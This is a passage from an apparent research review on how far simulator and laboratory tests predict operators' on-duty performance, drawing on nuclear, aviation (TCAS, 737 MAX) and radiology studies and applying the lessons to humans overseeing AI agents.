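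People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the difference does not show that spending longer helps people find defects. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62 percent versus 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so counting keystrokes would be a bad way to measure how carefully people work. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate successes from misses, which suggests that the strong result for gaze in the dial experiment may not carry over to reading code.

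The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. They had also learned to expect problems, and one said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round figure is therefore the better estimate of how an unsuspecting operator would perform, although with only 36 tasks its 95 percent confidence interval is about 16 to 44 percent.

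The study reports no false-alarm rate for the correct code, so nobody can calculate *d′* from it. Better-targeted checks suggest that participants became more sensitive to defects, but participants may also have become more suspicious of all the code. The researchers could test this by counting how often participants in each round tried to fix code that was already correct.

The effect of a visible failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect does fade this quickly, a study that stages failures back to back will overestimate how many silent defects an operator would catch after a long run of good work.

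## How do people behave differently when they know it is a test?

Participants can expect trouble even before the first staged failure, because they have signed a consent form, someone is watching them, and they can guess that a simulator study will involve something going wrong.

Shirley and Smidts, in *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, drew on research with flight, driving and anaesthesia simulators to list the ways a simulator can distort behaviour in a nuclear control room. Some of the distortions come from the equipment. In their own simulator at Ohio State University, the alarm labels on the wall screens were too small to read, students had trouble working some of the switches, and a few got headaches. The rest, which they call motivational biases, come from the artificial situation:

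| Bias | What happens | Likely effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervigilance | People are unusually alert because someone is watching or because they expect trouble | Better than at work |
| Cavalier behaviour | People take less care because nothing is real | Worse |
| Incentive effects | A reward or a grade makes people try harder | Better |
| Prominent hypothesis | People expect a particular accident and look for signs of it | Better if they guess right, worse if they guess wrong |
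| Policy response | People follow the official procedure because someone is watching, although they might skip steps at work | Usually better, sometimes slower |

### Being watched with nothing at stake

Hypervigilance can be very common in simulations. Shirley and Smidts cite a 2002 study of simulated anaesthesia by Hotchkiss, Biddle and Fallacaro. In at least 64 percent of the scenarios, the person giving the anaesthetic anticipated that something would go wrong. In nearly 70 percent they paid too much attention to the monitors, and in 26 percent the camera was a significant distraction.

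The usual remedy is to absorb people in a cover task. The anaesthesia researchers asked participants to supervise a junior colleague, which made them less vigilant. In a nuclear simulator, operators can carry out routine maintenance, as long as it does not affect the part of the plant that is about to fail. However, a cover task also uses up attention. If it is more demanding than the real job, people will miss failures they would have caught at work, so researchers need to know how busy the real job is before they choose the task.

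Filming people can also improve their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mention an experiment in which people found more targets when researchers filmed them. Even without a camera, an operator may follow every step of a procedure in front of a regulator but skip some on an ordinary night shift. Shirley and Smidts suggest making studies truly anonymous, and expect this to matter more for professionals than for students. But a truly anonymous study can't test predictive validity, because researchers can't compare participants' results with their later performance at work.

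Researchers often use rewards to counter carelessness, but a large reward can make people more vigilant than they would be at work. Shirley and Smidts recommend rewarding honest effort instead of a perfect result. Even then, participants have less to lose than real operators. Rewarding specific discoveries has another drawback, because it reveals what to look for. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for finding different targets improved the detection of rare ones, compared with equal rewards. In the email simulator, a bonus for each wrong deletion caught would lead participants to watch the deletions from the start.

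### An experiment with student operators

Shirley and Smidts tried to measure some of these biases with 30 students on a nuclear operations course. The students worked in pairs. One read out the procedures and directed the other, who worked the controls. The analysis covers 41 sessions. Nine are from 2014, when many questionnaires were never returned, and 32 are from 2015.

Some sessions were practice and others were part of the final exam. The accidents were either familiar from the course or more complicated versions of those. Half of the 2015 crews faced only familiar accidents, while the rest faced a mixture. The 2015 students also had more simulator training than the 2014 students.

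The researchers recorded how long each crew took to shut down the reactor, and then how long it took to settle on a procedure for a specific accident. They divided each time by the average for the same scenario, so a value of 1.1 means 10 percent slower than average. Students also rated how real the simulator felt and said which accidents they had expected and whether they worried about their grades.

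To analyse the results, Shirley and Smidts used structural equation models, which estimate chains of influence. Suppose an exam changes how unreal the simulator feels by *a*, and each extra step of unreality changes the response time by *b*. The exam then has an indirect effect of *a* × *b*. If it also has a direct effect, *c′*, the total is:

*c* = *c′* + *ab*

Students rated the simulator as less unreal in exams than in practice, by 1.12 steps on a five-step scale. Each step of unreality added about 7 percent to the shutdown time, so through this indirect effect crews shut down the reactor about 8 percent faster in an exam (−1.12 × 0.071 = −0.08). The final model had no direct effect of exams, which fits the idea that students were slower in practice because they took it less seriously. But the 2015 exams came after the practice sessions, so the simulator may have felt more real only because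 the students had got used to it.

Students who had expected the wrong accident shut down the reactor sooner but took longer to diagnose the problem. Any severe accident calls for a shutdown, so expecting an accident helps even when the crew has guessed the wrong one. But the crew has to give up that guess before it can diagnose the actual accident.

Shirley and Smidts also showed how the model could convert simulator times into control room times. They assumed that in a real control room unreality would fall by two steps, false expectations would fall from 0.14 to zero, and worry would rise by one step. The estimated changes are:

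Shutdown: 0.071 × (−2) − 0.493 × (−0.14) = −0.073

Diagnosis: 0.421 × (−0.14) − 0.067 × 1 = −0.126

A shutdown that took 530 seconds in the simulator would take about 491 in the control room, and a diagnosis that took 895 seconds would take about 782, so real operators would be about two and a half minutes faster overall. Shirley and Smidts present these figures only as a demonstration. They note that people generally expect real operators to be slower, partly because real operators don't know an accident is coming.

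Their caution is justified, because none of the four effects in the calculation reaches the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and nobody measured the control room values. With only 41 sessions, the test of the model's overall fit had a power of 0.16, meaning a 16 percent chance of recognising a very well-fitting model. They recommend roughly 200 to 300 sessions, with experienced operators. The students also reported their expectations only after reviewing a video of the session, when they already knew which accident had occurred. The method is still useful because it lets researchers measure and test the impression that a simulator feels unreal.

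### Expectation and surprise

In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots regularly practise. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as they are presented in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar versions. When the emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were slower, less appropriate and more varied from pilot to pilot. A test with a predictable failure can therefore show that people know a procedure without showing that they will recognise when to use it.

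People who know what will happen in a test can react sooner than they would in a real emergency, which can change the outcome. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 shortly after it left LaGuardia Airport in New York, and the crew landed on the Hudson River. The NTSB used simulator flights to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Pilots who turned back immediately, knowing what was about to happen and what they were going to do, landed successfully in seven of 13 attempts at LaGuardia and one of two at nearby Teterboro. When investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and choosing a response, the simulated aircraft crashed.

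The flights with an immediate turn showed whether the aircraft could glide that far, but not what a surprised crew could have done. A test of a stop button has the same limitation if participants know that the agent is about to fail. It can show how quickly someone can press the button, but not how quickly an operator who is busy with other work will decide to press it.

One remedy is a blind design, in which participants don't know which failure is coming or whether there will be one. Ideally, the person running the session doesn't know either, so that their behavior can't give it away. The researchers then have to withhold part of the study's purpose, explain it afterwards, and rely on early participants not to tell later ones.

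Staging only one unannounced failure per person preserves the surprise but requires many more participants. Shirley and Smidts recommend adding sessions of routine work in which no accident occurs. These sessions make a failure harder to predict, but researchers have to pay for simulator time in which they collect no data on how people respond to failures. Participants also know they are in a study, so they may still expect a failure to some degree, even if only one is staged and it is unannounced.

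### When failures are too common

Tests usually contain far more failures than real work does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the example of breast screening in North America, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. In a standard laboratory search task, the target is present half the time.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people can miss targets simply because the targets are rare. Participants searched cluttered images somewhat like those at an airport security checkpoint. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

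Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested whether people had failed to see the rare targets or had just answered too quickly. Twenty young adults each looked for tools among other objects in 1,400 images. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools they missed:

| Images with a tool | No corrections allowed | Corrections allowed |
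|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were therefore slips. People had got into the habit of answering "no tool" and realised a moment too late that they had seen one. An operator who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day could make the same slip, so an undo button might prevent some errors that a clearer warning would not. But the participants spent less than three seconds on each image on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so Fleck and Mitroff doubt that such slips explain many of radiologists' errors.

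Among people who could not correct their answers, false alarms fell from 0.70 percent when half the images had a tool to 0.06 percent when 2 percent did. Applying the signal detection formulas to the group averages gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 3.7 in both cases, so people could tell the images apart equally well. The criterion (*c*) rises from 0.59 to 1.37, which means people were much more reluctant to report a tool when tools were rare.

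Other experiments show the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, so the average shift may be too high. The analysis also left out more than half of the qualifying comparisons for lack of data.

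The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. For someone searching for rare targets, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Many real operators get no feedback, so experiments that provide it may exaggerate how much rarity affects operators. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people start to count milder cases as examples of the rare category. An operator who seldom sees a dangerous request might begin to block harmless ones. Researchers should therefore give participants the same feedback that operators get on the job.

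### The arithmetic of rare failures

The prevalence of dangerous requests also changes how often a block is correct, even if the operator's behaviour stays the same. Ines, the imaginary operator from the signal detection example, blocks 66 percent of dangerous requests and 20 percent of safe ones. If 34 percent of requests are dangerous, about 63 percent of her blocks are correct, but if only one in 1,000 is dangerous, about 0.3 percent are.

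In practice, she would probably become more reluctant to block. The last column of the table shows what would happen if her criterion rose by as much as it did in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment while her sensitivity stayed the same:

| | 34% dangerous | 0.1% dangerous | 0.1% dangerous, higher criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 34,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 22,440 | 66 | 36 |
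| Safe requests blocked | 13,200 | 19,980 | About 5,200 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 63% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

In the test with many dangerous requests, Ines looks like a useful safeguard because most of her blocks prevent harm. With the same skill in live oversight, she would stop about 300 requests for each dangerous one she caught. Her colleagues would complain, and she would have good reason to block less. If she did, she would raise far fewer false alarms but catch only 36 of the 100 dangerous requests.

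A company that wants to predict her performance at work therefore needs both a realistic prevalence and her false-alarm rate. If it knows the real prevalence, it can adjust the share of her blocks that were correct with arithmetic, but it can't calculate how far her criterion will move by arithmetic alone.

A particular type of failure can be much rarer than failures in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An operator who is good at spotting the agent's usual mistakes may similarly be poor at spotting one it has never made before.

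The most direct remedy is a long run in which almost nothing goes wrong, but this takes a lot of participants' time. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to review, a participant needs almost three hours to see one dangerous request. Comparing two screens with 93 people each would take more than 500 hours in total. Researchers can shorten the run to, say, 200 requests with one failure near the end, but the failure is then five times as common as it should be.

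Employers may prefer to make rare failures seem more common, so that operators stay alert. Becker and colleagues tested this on 102 students who searched for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that all had a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. The extra displays raised the overall prevalence to 25 percent. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from the higher perceived prevalence, not the feedback, and applied mainly to targets that resembled those in the extra displays.

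False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent in Becker and colleagues' experiment. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier work, bursts of frequent targets also raised false alarms. Extra failures may therefore improve oversight at work, but in a study they can inflate the catch rate researchers are trying to measure.

### Radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

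Radiology offers a rare chance to compare how the same people judge the same cases in a test and at work. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists re-read breast scans they had already read in the clinic, mixed with scans that were new to them. The test sets contained more abnormal cases than usual. The radiologists performed significantly better, and differed less from one another, in the clinic than in the laboratory.

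Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that those radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic, which could explain why they did better there. The result therefore may not mean that people take less care when no patient depends on the answer. In their own study, Soh and colleagues kept the information available in the test and the clinic as similar as possible. Ten expert readers each re-read 200 of their own past cases, about 10 percent of which had cancer, compared with under 1 percent in ordinary screening. Typical accuracy scores were higher in the test than in the clinic, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten readers.

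The way the researchers chose the cases may explain some of this rise. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. Missed cancers were so scarce that five of the sets had fewer than ten, even after a search of about five years of records. The sets therefore contained an unusually high share of past misses. Readers who are not perfectly consistent would catch some of these on a second attempt, even if they behaved the same way in the test as at work.

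The readers' decisions in the test agreed fairly well with their decisions in the clinic. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.72 to 0.73 when they could see the patient's earlier scans. When five other readers took the same test twice, their two sets of answers agreed only slightly better, at 0.77, so much of the disagreement between test and clinic may be ordinary inconsistency. Without the earlier scans, agreement between test and clinic fell to 0.69, which suggests that a test should give people the same information they have at work.

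Where people take the test seems to matter less. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 test readings at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant difference in performance. Participants in both places knew they were taking a test, so the comparison can't show how they would have read the same scans for real patients.

### Why the distortions can't be assumed to cancel

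Hypervigilance, rewards, correct expectations and frequent failures tend to raise the catch rate, while carelessness, wrong expectations and an overly demanding cover task tend to lower it. These influences don't necessarily cancel out, and their net effect depends on who takes part. For example, a professional who fears a bad report may be too careful, and a student who wants to go home may not be careful enough.

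The distortions can also differ between parts of a response. In Shirley and Smidts's experiment, participants were faster to shut down and slower to diagnose when their expectations were wrong. If the two changes were equal, they would cancel out and the total time would look normal. Someone who used the shutdown time to set a safety system's delay would make it too short.

A simulator can match the average catch rate at work and still hide the difference between two designs. Suppose that at work, operators catch 30 percent of an agent's wrong deletions with a plain log and 70 percent with a screen that highlights them. In a simulator, half the participants are so alert that they read everything and catch 90 percent with either design. The other half don't take the test seriously and catch 10 percent with either. The average is 50 percent in both settings, but the company would conclude from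 the simulator that highlighting makes no difference.

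## Do pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators respond on duty as they do in simulators?

Researchers have measured pilots' responses to collision warnings both in simulators and on duty, which they have done for few other operator behaviours. The warnings come from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft carry. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and first alerts the pilots to any that may come too close. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, a command to climb, descend, level off or keep to a certain vertical speed. The command is a last safeguard for when neither the air traffic controller nor the crew has kept two aircraft apart.

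The designers of TCAS assumed that pilots would begin to respond within five seconds and then accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity. An early simulator study for NASA by Chappell supported this assumption, concluding that pilots used the system effectively within the time it allowed. Later radar recordings were less encouraging.

### One command, several definitions of compliance

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, report that airline pilots in a simulator complied fully with the advisories in 68 percent of runs. The simulator had a working TCAS, and an air traffic controller directed each pilot in a busy stream of traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth. Pritchett and Fleming urged the pilots to use their best judgment.

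On average, the pilots complied for 96.6 percent of the time a command lasted. If both figures cover the same runs, the runs without full compliance must have averaged about 89 percent, so the typical lapse was short.

Pilots seem to follow collision-avoidance commands much less often on duty than in simulators. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites an analysis of US radar data by Olson and Olszta, which put compliance at 41 percent for climb commands and 59 percent for descend commands. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of European radar recordings for EUROCONTROL, the air navigation organisation. They could not score 144 of the 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds. Pilots followed 38 percent of the other 1,032.

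These studies used very different definitions of compliance:

| Study | Commands scored | What counted as compliance | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pritchett and Fleming, simulator | Commands in staged traffic events | Full compliance | 68% of runs |
| Olson and Olszta, US radar | Climb and descend | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction | Climb 41%, descend 59% |
| Londner and Moss, US radar | 80,955 first commands to climb or descend | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | Climb 44%, descend 77% |
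| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A | 1,032 first commands, mostly to level off | The required vertical speed after 8 seconds | All 38%, climb 22%, descend 25% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method B | Climb, descend and level off | Sufficient progress towards the required speed after 8 seconds | All 55%, climb 30%, descend 34% |

The American criterion is lenient: a pilot can meet it by climbing at 400 feet per minute, about a quarter of the 1,500 that a TCAS climb command normally requires. Cleveland (2013), in *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display*, calls this definition "generous" and notes that only 50 to 60 percent of aircraft met it during six months of US monitoring.

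Method A, the stricter European criterion, is so strict that a pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed can fail it. A quarter of gravity is about 8 feet per second, every second, and 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. For an aircraft in level flight, the time needed is therefore:

5 + 25/8 ≈ 8.1 seconds

The pilot is slightly too late to pass a check at eight seconds. If the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when the command to climb arrives, the pilot needs more than 11 seconds. The radar data also update only every four seconds, so nobody knows exactly when each command began.

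Michalski and Drozdowski developed Method B to deal with this problem. It allows the pilot five seconds to react, assumes the standard acceleration, and checks whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed enough so far. It also allows for an error of 300 feet per minute in the radar data. The International Air Transport Association's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends that airlines use Method B to monitor their own pilots.

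The choice of method matters most for the worst kind of error, a response opposite to the command. Under Method A, 34 percent of responses were "opposite", and IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, describes these pilots as having manoeuvred in the opposite direction. But Method A can also count a pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed. Of the 348 cases, 315 were commands to level off. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS gives that command, a pilot who responds as assumed is still climbing at about 560 feet per minute eight seconds later, which Method A can count as opposite. Under Method B, which counts only changes of speed in the wrong direction, the share of opposite responses is 1 percent.

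Responses to climb commands remain poor under either method. Of the 148 pilots who received one, 35 showed no detectable response after eight seconds, and another 61 responded in the right direction but too weakly. The compliance rate is 22, 30 or 74 percent, depending on the definition. The 74 percent figure counts the weak responses and four excessive ones as compliance.

Subtracting any of these figures from the simulator's 68 percent would not measure the effect of being in a simulator. For a fair comparison, researchers could score the simulator recordings as if they had come from radar, sampling the altitude every few seconds, keeping only the first climb and descend commands, and applying the same threshold and time limit. They would also need to match the traffic situations, which strongly affect what pilots do.

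EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* gives another figure, from a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who said they had not followed 15 percent of commands. Some may have forgotten or left out their lapses. A pilot who levels off a few seconds late would also probably report following the command, even though that response would fail Method A.

### Why pilots decline a command

Not following a command can be a deliberate choice. In the United States, crews may decline if they believe complying would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft well enough to keep clear of it. In Europe, guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA requires pilots to follow commands promptly and accurately. Pritchett and Fleming told pilots to use "best judgment", which is closer to the American rule, so their results might have been different if they had told pilots to obey every command.

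TCAS also issues many commands when nothing is wrong. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, studied 36,689 commands near five groups of US airports. About two thirds occurred when aircraft passed 500 feet apart vertically, which is a normal and legal distance between some kinds of traffic. TCAS reacts to distances below 600 feet, so it can issue a command even when everyone is following the rules. Most of these commands required little or no change from pilots, so they alone can't explain why pilots ignore commands to climb. But pilots may still learn from them that a command often comes without real danger.

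Londner and Moss measured which circumstances mattered most. Two stood out:

- **Reversing direction.** When the command opposed the aircraft's current vertical movement, for example by telling a descending pilot to climb, 29 percent complied. Their figures imply that about 71 percent complied otherwise.
- **Parallel runways.** When two aircraft were approaching parallel runways, 45 percent complied, compared with 62 percent elsewhere.

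When both applied, only 7 percent complied. Obeying a climb command during an approach means abandoning the landing and going around for another attempt. The pilots can often see the other aircraft beside them, so many presumably decide the command is unnecessary. But IATA advises crews to go around whenever they receive a climb command in landing configuration.

A clear view of the other aircraft can't fully explain why pilots didn't follow climb commands. Pilots are less likely to see other traffic at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster. Yet above about 29,000 feet, European pilots followed only four of 28 climb commands under Method A.

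The simulator has some relative validity, because some of the same situations are difficult in it and in real flight. Londner and Moss report that Pritchett and Fleming's research also suggested that pilots are more willing to obey a climb command when they are already climbing. European pilots showed the same pattern under Method B, with 40 percent following climb commands if they were already climbing and 25 percent if they were descending. The pattern did not hold for descend commands, which 37 percent followed if already descending and 43 percent if climbing.

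Later simulator studies let the autopilot carry out TCAS commands by itself. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, reports that pilots let it do so in 83 percent of runs. Those who switched it off had generally received confusing TCAS commands and conflicting instructions from air traffic control. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) adds that pilots switched it off in some of the same situations in which pilots had historically failed to comply by hand. A designer could therefore use a simulator to find situations in which pilots will resist a command, even without knowing how often they will do so in service.

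Even an accurate average compliance rate from real flights can give the wrong estimate of risk. Suppose TCAS issues 50 commands in dangerous situations, where pilots obey half the time, and 50 in harmless ones, where they obey 80 percent of the time. The average is 65 percent. An analyst who applied that average to the dangerous commands would expect pilots to disobey 17 or 18 of them, when they actually disobey 25.

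Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million close encounters between aircraft. They estimated a higher collision risk when the chance of a pilot responding varied with the situation than when they used one average. The average understated the risk because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding helped most. A company that tests people overseeing an AI agent could make the same mistake if it measured one overall catch rate and applied it to every kind of failure.

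### The Boeing 737 MAX

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes simulator tests that Boeing used to check an assumption about how pilots would respond to an automation failure. The report also describes two later crashes, which showed that the assumption was unsafe.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS moved the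 stabiliser again after five seconds.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it should not, pilots would readily recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls. It also assumed they would immediately counteract it and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The procedure includes moving two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor, then adjusting the stabiliser by hand. On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be.

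To test pilots' responses, Boeing made the stabiliser in an engineering flight simulator move as far and as fast as MCAS would move it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the controls become heavier and notice the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor, because it wanted to study how pilots responded to the unwanted movement whatever had caused it, it told the NTSB.

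On the real aircraft, a faulty sensor set off several other alerts. The stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of an approaching stall, and the crew saw messages about conflicting airspeed readings and conflicting altitude readings. Boeing's tests included none of these alerts, and the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not cover them either.

Three crews faced this combination of alerts in service:

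| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Countered several nose-down movements, then used the cutout switches. The captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned, and he cut it out again. | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. Countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. | All 189 people on board died |
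| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | Countered two movements, then apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and the crew had to keep pulling back. Shortly before impact, the data suggest that the motor was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down. | All 157 people on board died |

All three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew that landed safely used the expected procedure, but only after several nose-down movements. After the first accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered changes to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a faulty sensor and included an instruction to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian accident happened four months later.

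Boeing's test checked whether pilots noticed a clear symptom and acted on it, but it made diagnosis unrealistically easy because only one thing was wrong. The accident crews had to work out which of several alerts mattered most while they struggled to control the plane. The NTSB points out that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response.

Researchers can easily repeat Boeing's omission if they stage only the visible effect of a failure and leave out whatever else its cause would have produced. In the email simulator, for example, they might script only the wrong deletions. If the real cause were a corrupted address book, the operator might also be dealing with bounced messages, complaints from colleagues and a storage warning. It is safer to put the fault into the simulated system and let all its effects follow.

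A fuller test might not have revealed the danger, because pilots who expect a failure may respond faster than a surprised crew. But the test could not have shown how the other alerts would affect a crew, because it did not include them.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany such a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. Other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners, and the FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem. The FAA should also develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, then include those methods in its rules. Finally, it should set standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts sound together, and require airliners to have these systems.

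A joint study by the FAA and the aviation industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not very satisfactory.

### False alerts in air traffic control

The 737 MAX tests made pilots' responses look better than they later proved, but laboratory research can also make operators look worse than they are. In many experiments, people who receive a lot of false alarms start to ignore true ones or respond to them more slowly, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

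The radar system that air traffic controllers use warns them when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the records of 495 alerts that controllers received on duty, 45 percent of which were false. The researchers found no evidence that controllers in centres with more false alerts ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly, although those centres also had more alerts to which controllers did not respond.

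A high rate of non-response can be harmless. Suppose two centres each receive 100 alerts, of which 30 are false at the first and 60 at the second. If the controllers ignore every false alert and act on every true one, the second centre has twice as many non-responses, although neither has missed a dangerous case. Researchers therefore have to score responses to true and false alerts separately, as in signal detection theory.

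Controllers may avoid the cry wolf effect because they also watch the aircraft on radar all the time. Wickens, Rice and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. In many laboratory tasks, participants have little besides the alarm to go on, or are too busy with another task to check it, so ignoring an unreliable alarm may be their best option.

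The false alerts may also have been easy to understand. A controller who sees two aircraft converge, and knows that one is about to level off, can tell why the system raised an alert and why it is unnecessary. Such an alert need not reduce trust in the next one, though an alarm that goes off for no visible reason probably reduces trust more. Training and the possible consequences of a collision could also keep controllers attentive, but the records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

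The study does not rule out a small effect. The researchers did not choose which centres had more false alerts, so differences in traffic or staff could have hidden such an effect. Serious conflicts that controllers fail to resolve are also rare, which makes a slight increase hard to detect.

Pilots' responses to TCAS look more like a cry wolf effect, since TCAS issues many commands in safe situations and pilots often disregard them. But the radar studies did not test whether pilots who had received more unnecessary commands were less likely to obey the next one. Responding can also be more disruptive for a pilot, who may have to abandon a landing to obey a command to climb, than for a controller, who can check an alert by looking at the screen.

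The important difference among people who oversee AI agents is whether they can check an alert independently. An operator who can see the files that an agent is about to delete is in a position like the controller's. The laboratory results may be a better guide to what operators will do when they see only the words "risky action", because their position is then closer to that of the laboratory participants.

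### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers also disagree about whether another well-known laboratory result, about the *degree of automation*, applies to skilled operators. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does. At a low degree, the machine might only highlight unusual readings. At a higher degree, it recommends an action, and at a still higher degree, it carries the action out.

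*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better in routine conditions and generally had less work to do. But when the automation failed, they performed worse, and they had a poorer grasp of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action.

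If the effect is general, a company faces this trade-off whenever it lets an AI agent choose actions instead of only presenting information.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with professional operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator. They did not find the predicted trade-off, and concluded that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work.

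Such a difference could arise because professional operators have advantages that a participant who learned an artificial task in an hour does not. They have years of training in how the plant works, and they can use many displays besides those of the automation. They also work in crews, so one person may notice what another has missed.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation). They argued that the nuclear study used a type of automation unsuitable for testing the prediction and did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off. They also criticised the study's measure of situation awareness and suggested that it may have had too little statistical power. They thought the operators' own ratings gave some support to the lumberjack effect.

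The objection about power is important because professional crews are hard to recruit. If 90 percent of crews recovered from a failure with a low degree of automation and only 50 percent with a high degree, a study with ten crews in each condition would have, at best, about an even chance of detecting even this large difference. One null result is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect, although it does count against the effect always being large.

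The laboratory evidence is also limited, because combining 18 experiments makes a result more reliable only for the kinds of people and tasks in those experiments. If most of them used novices and simple tasks, more experiments like them would not show how an experienced crew would respond. The two sets of findings are compatible if expertise and extra information reduce the drawbacks of high automation without eliminating them. Researchers could test this by giving novices and professionals the same automation, the same failure and the same measures.

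The dispute is about whether results from simple simulations hold in realistic ones, and neither side's evidence comes from operators on duty. The nuclear simulator was more realistic than a laboratory task, but its operators still knew that no reactor was at risk. Neither side has tested whether results from a realistic simulation hold in a working plant.

### Calibrating simulator times in nuclear plants

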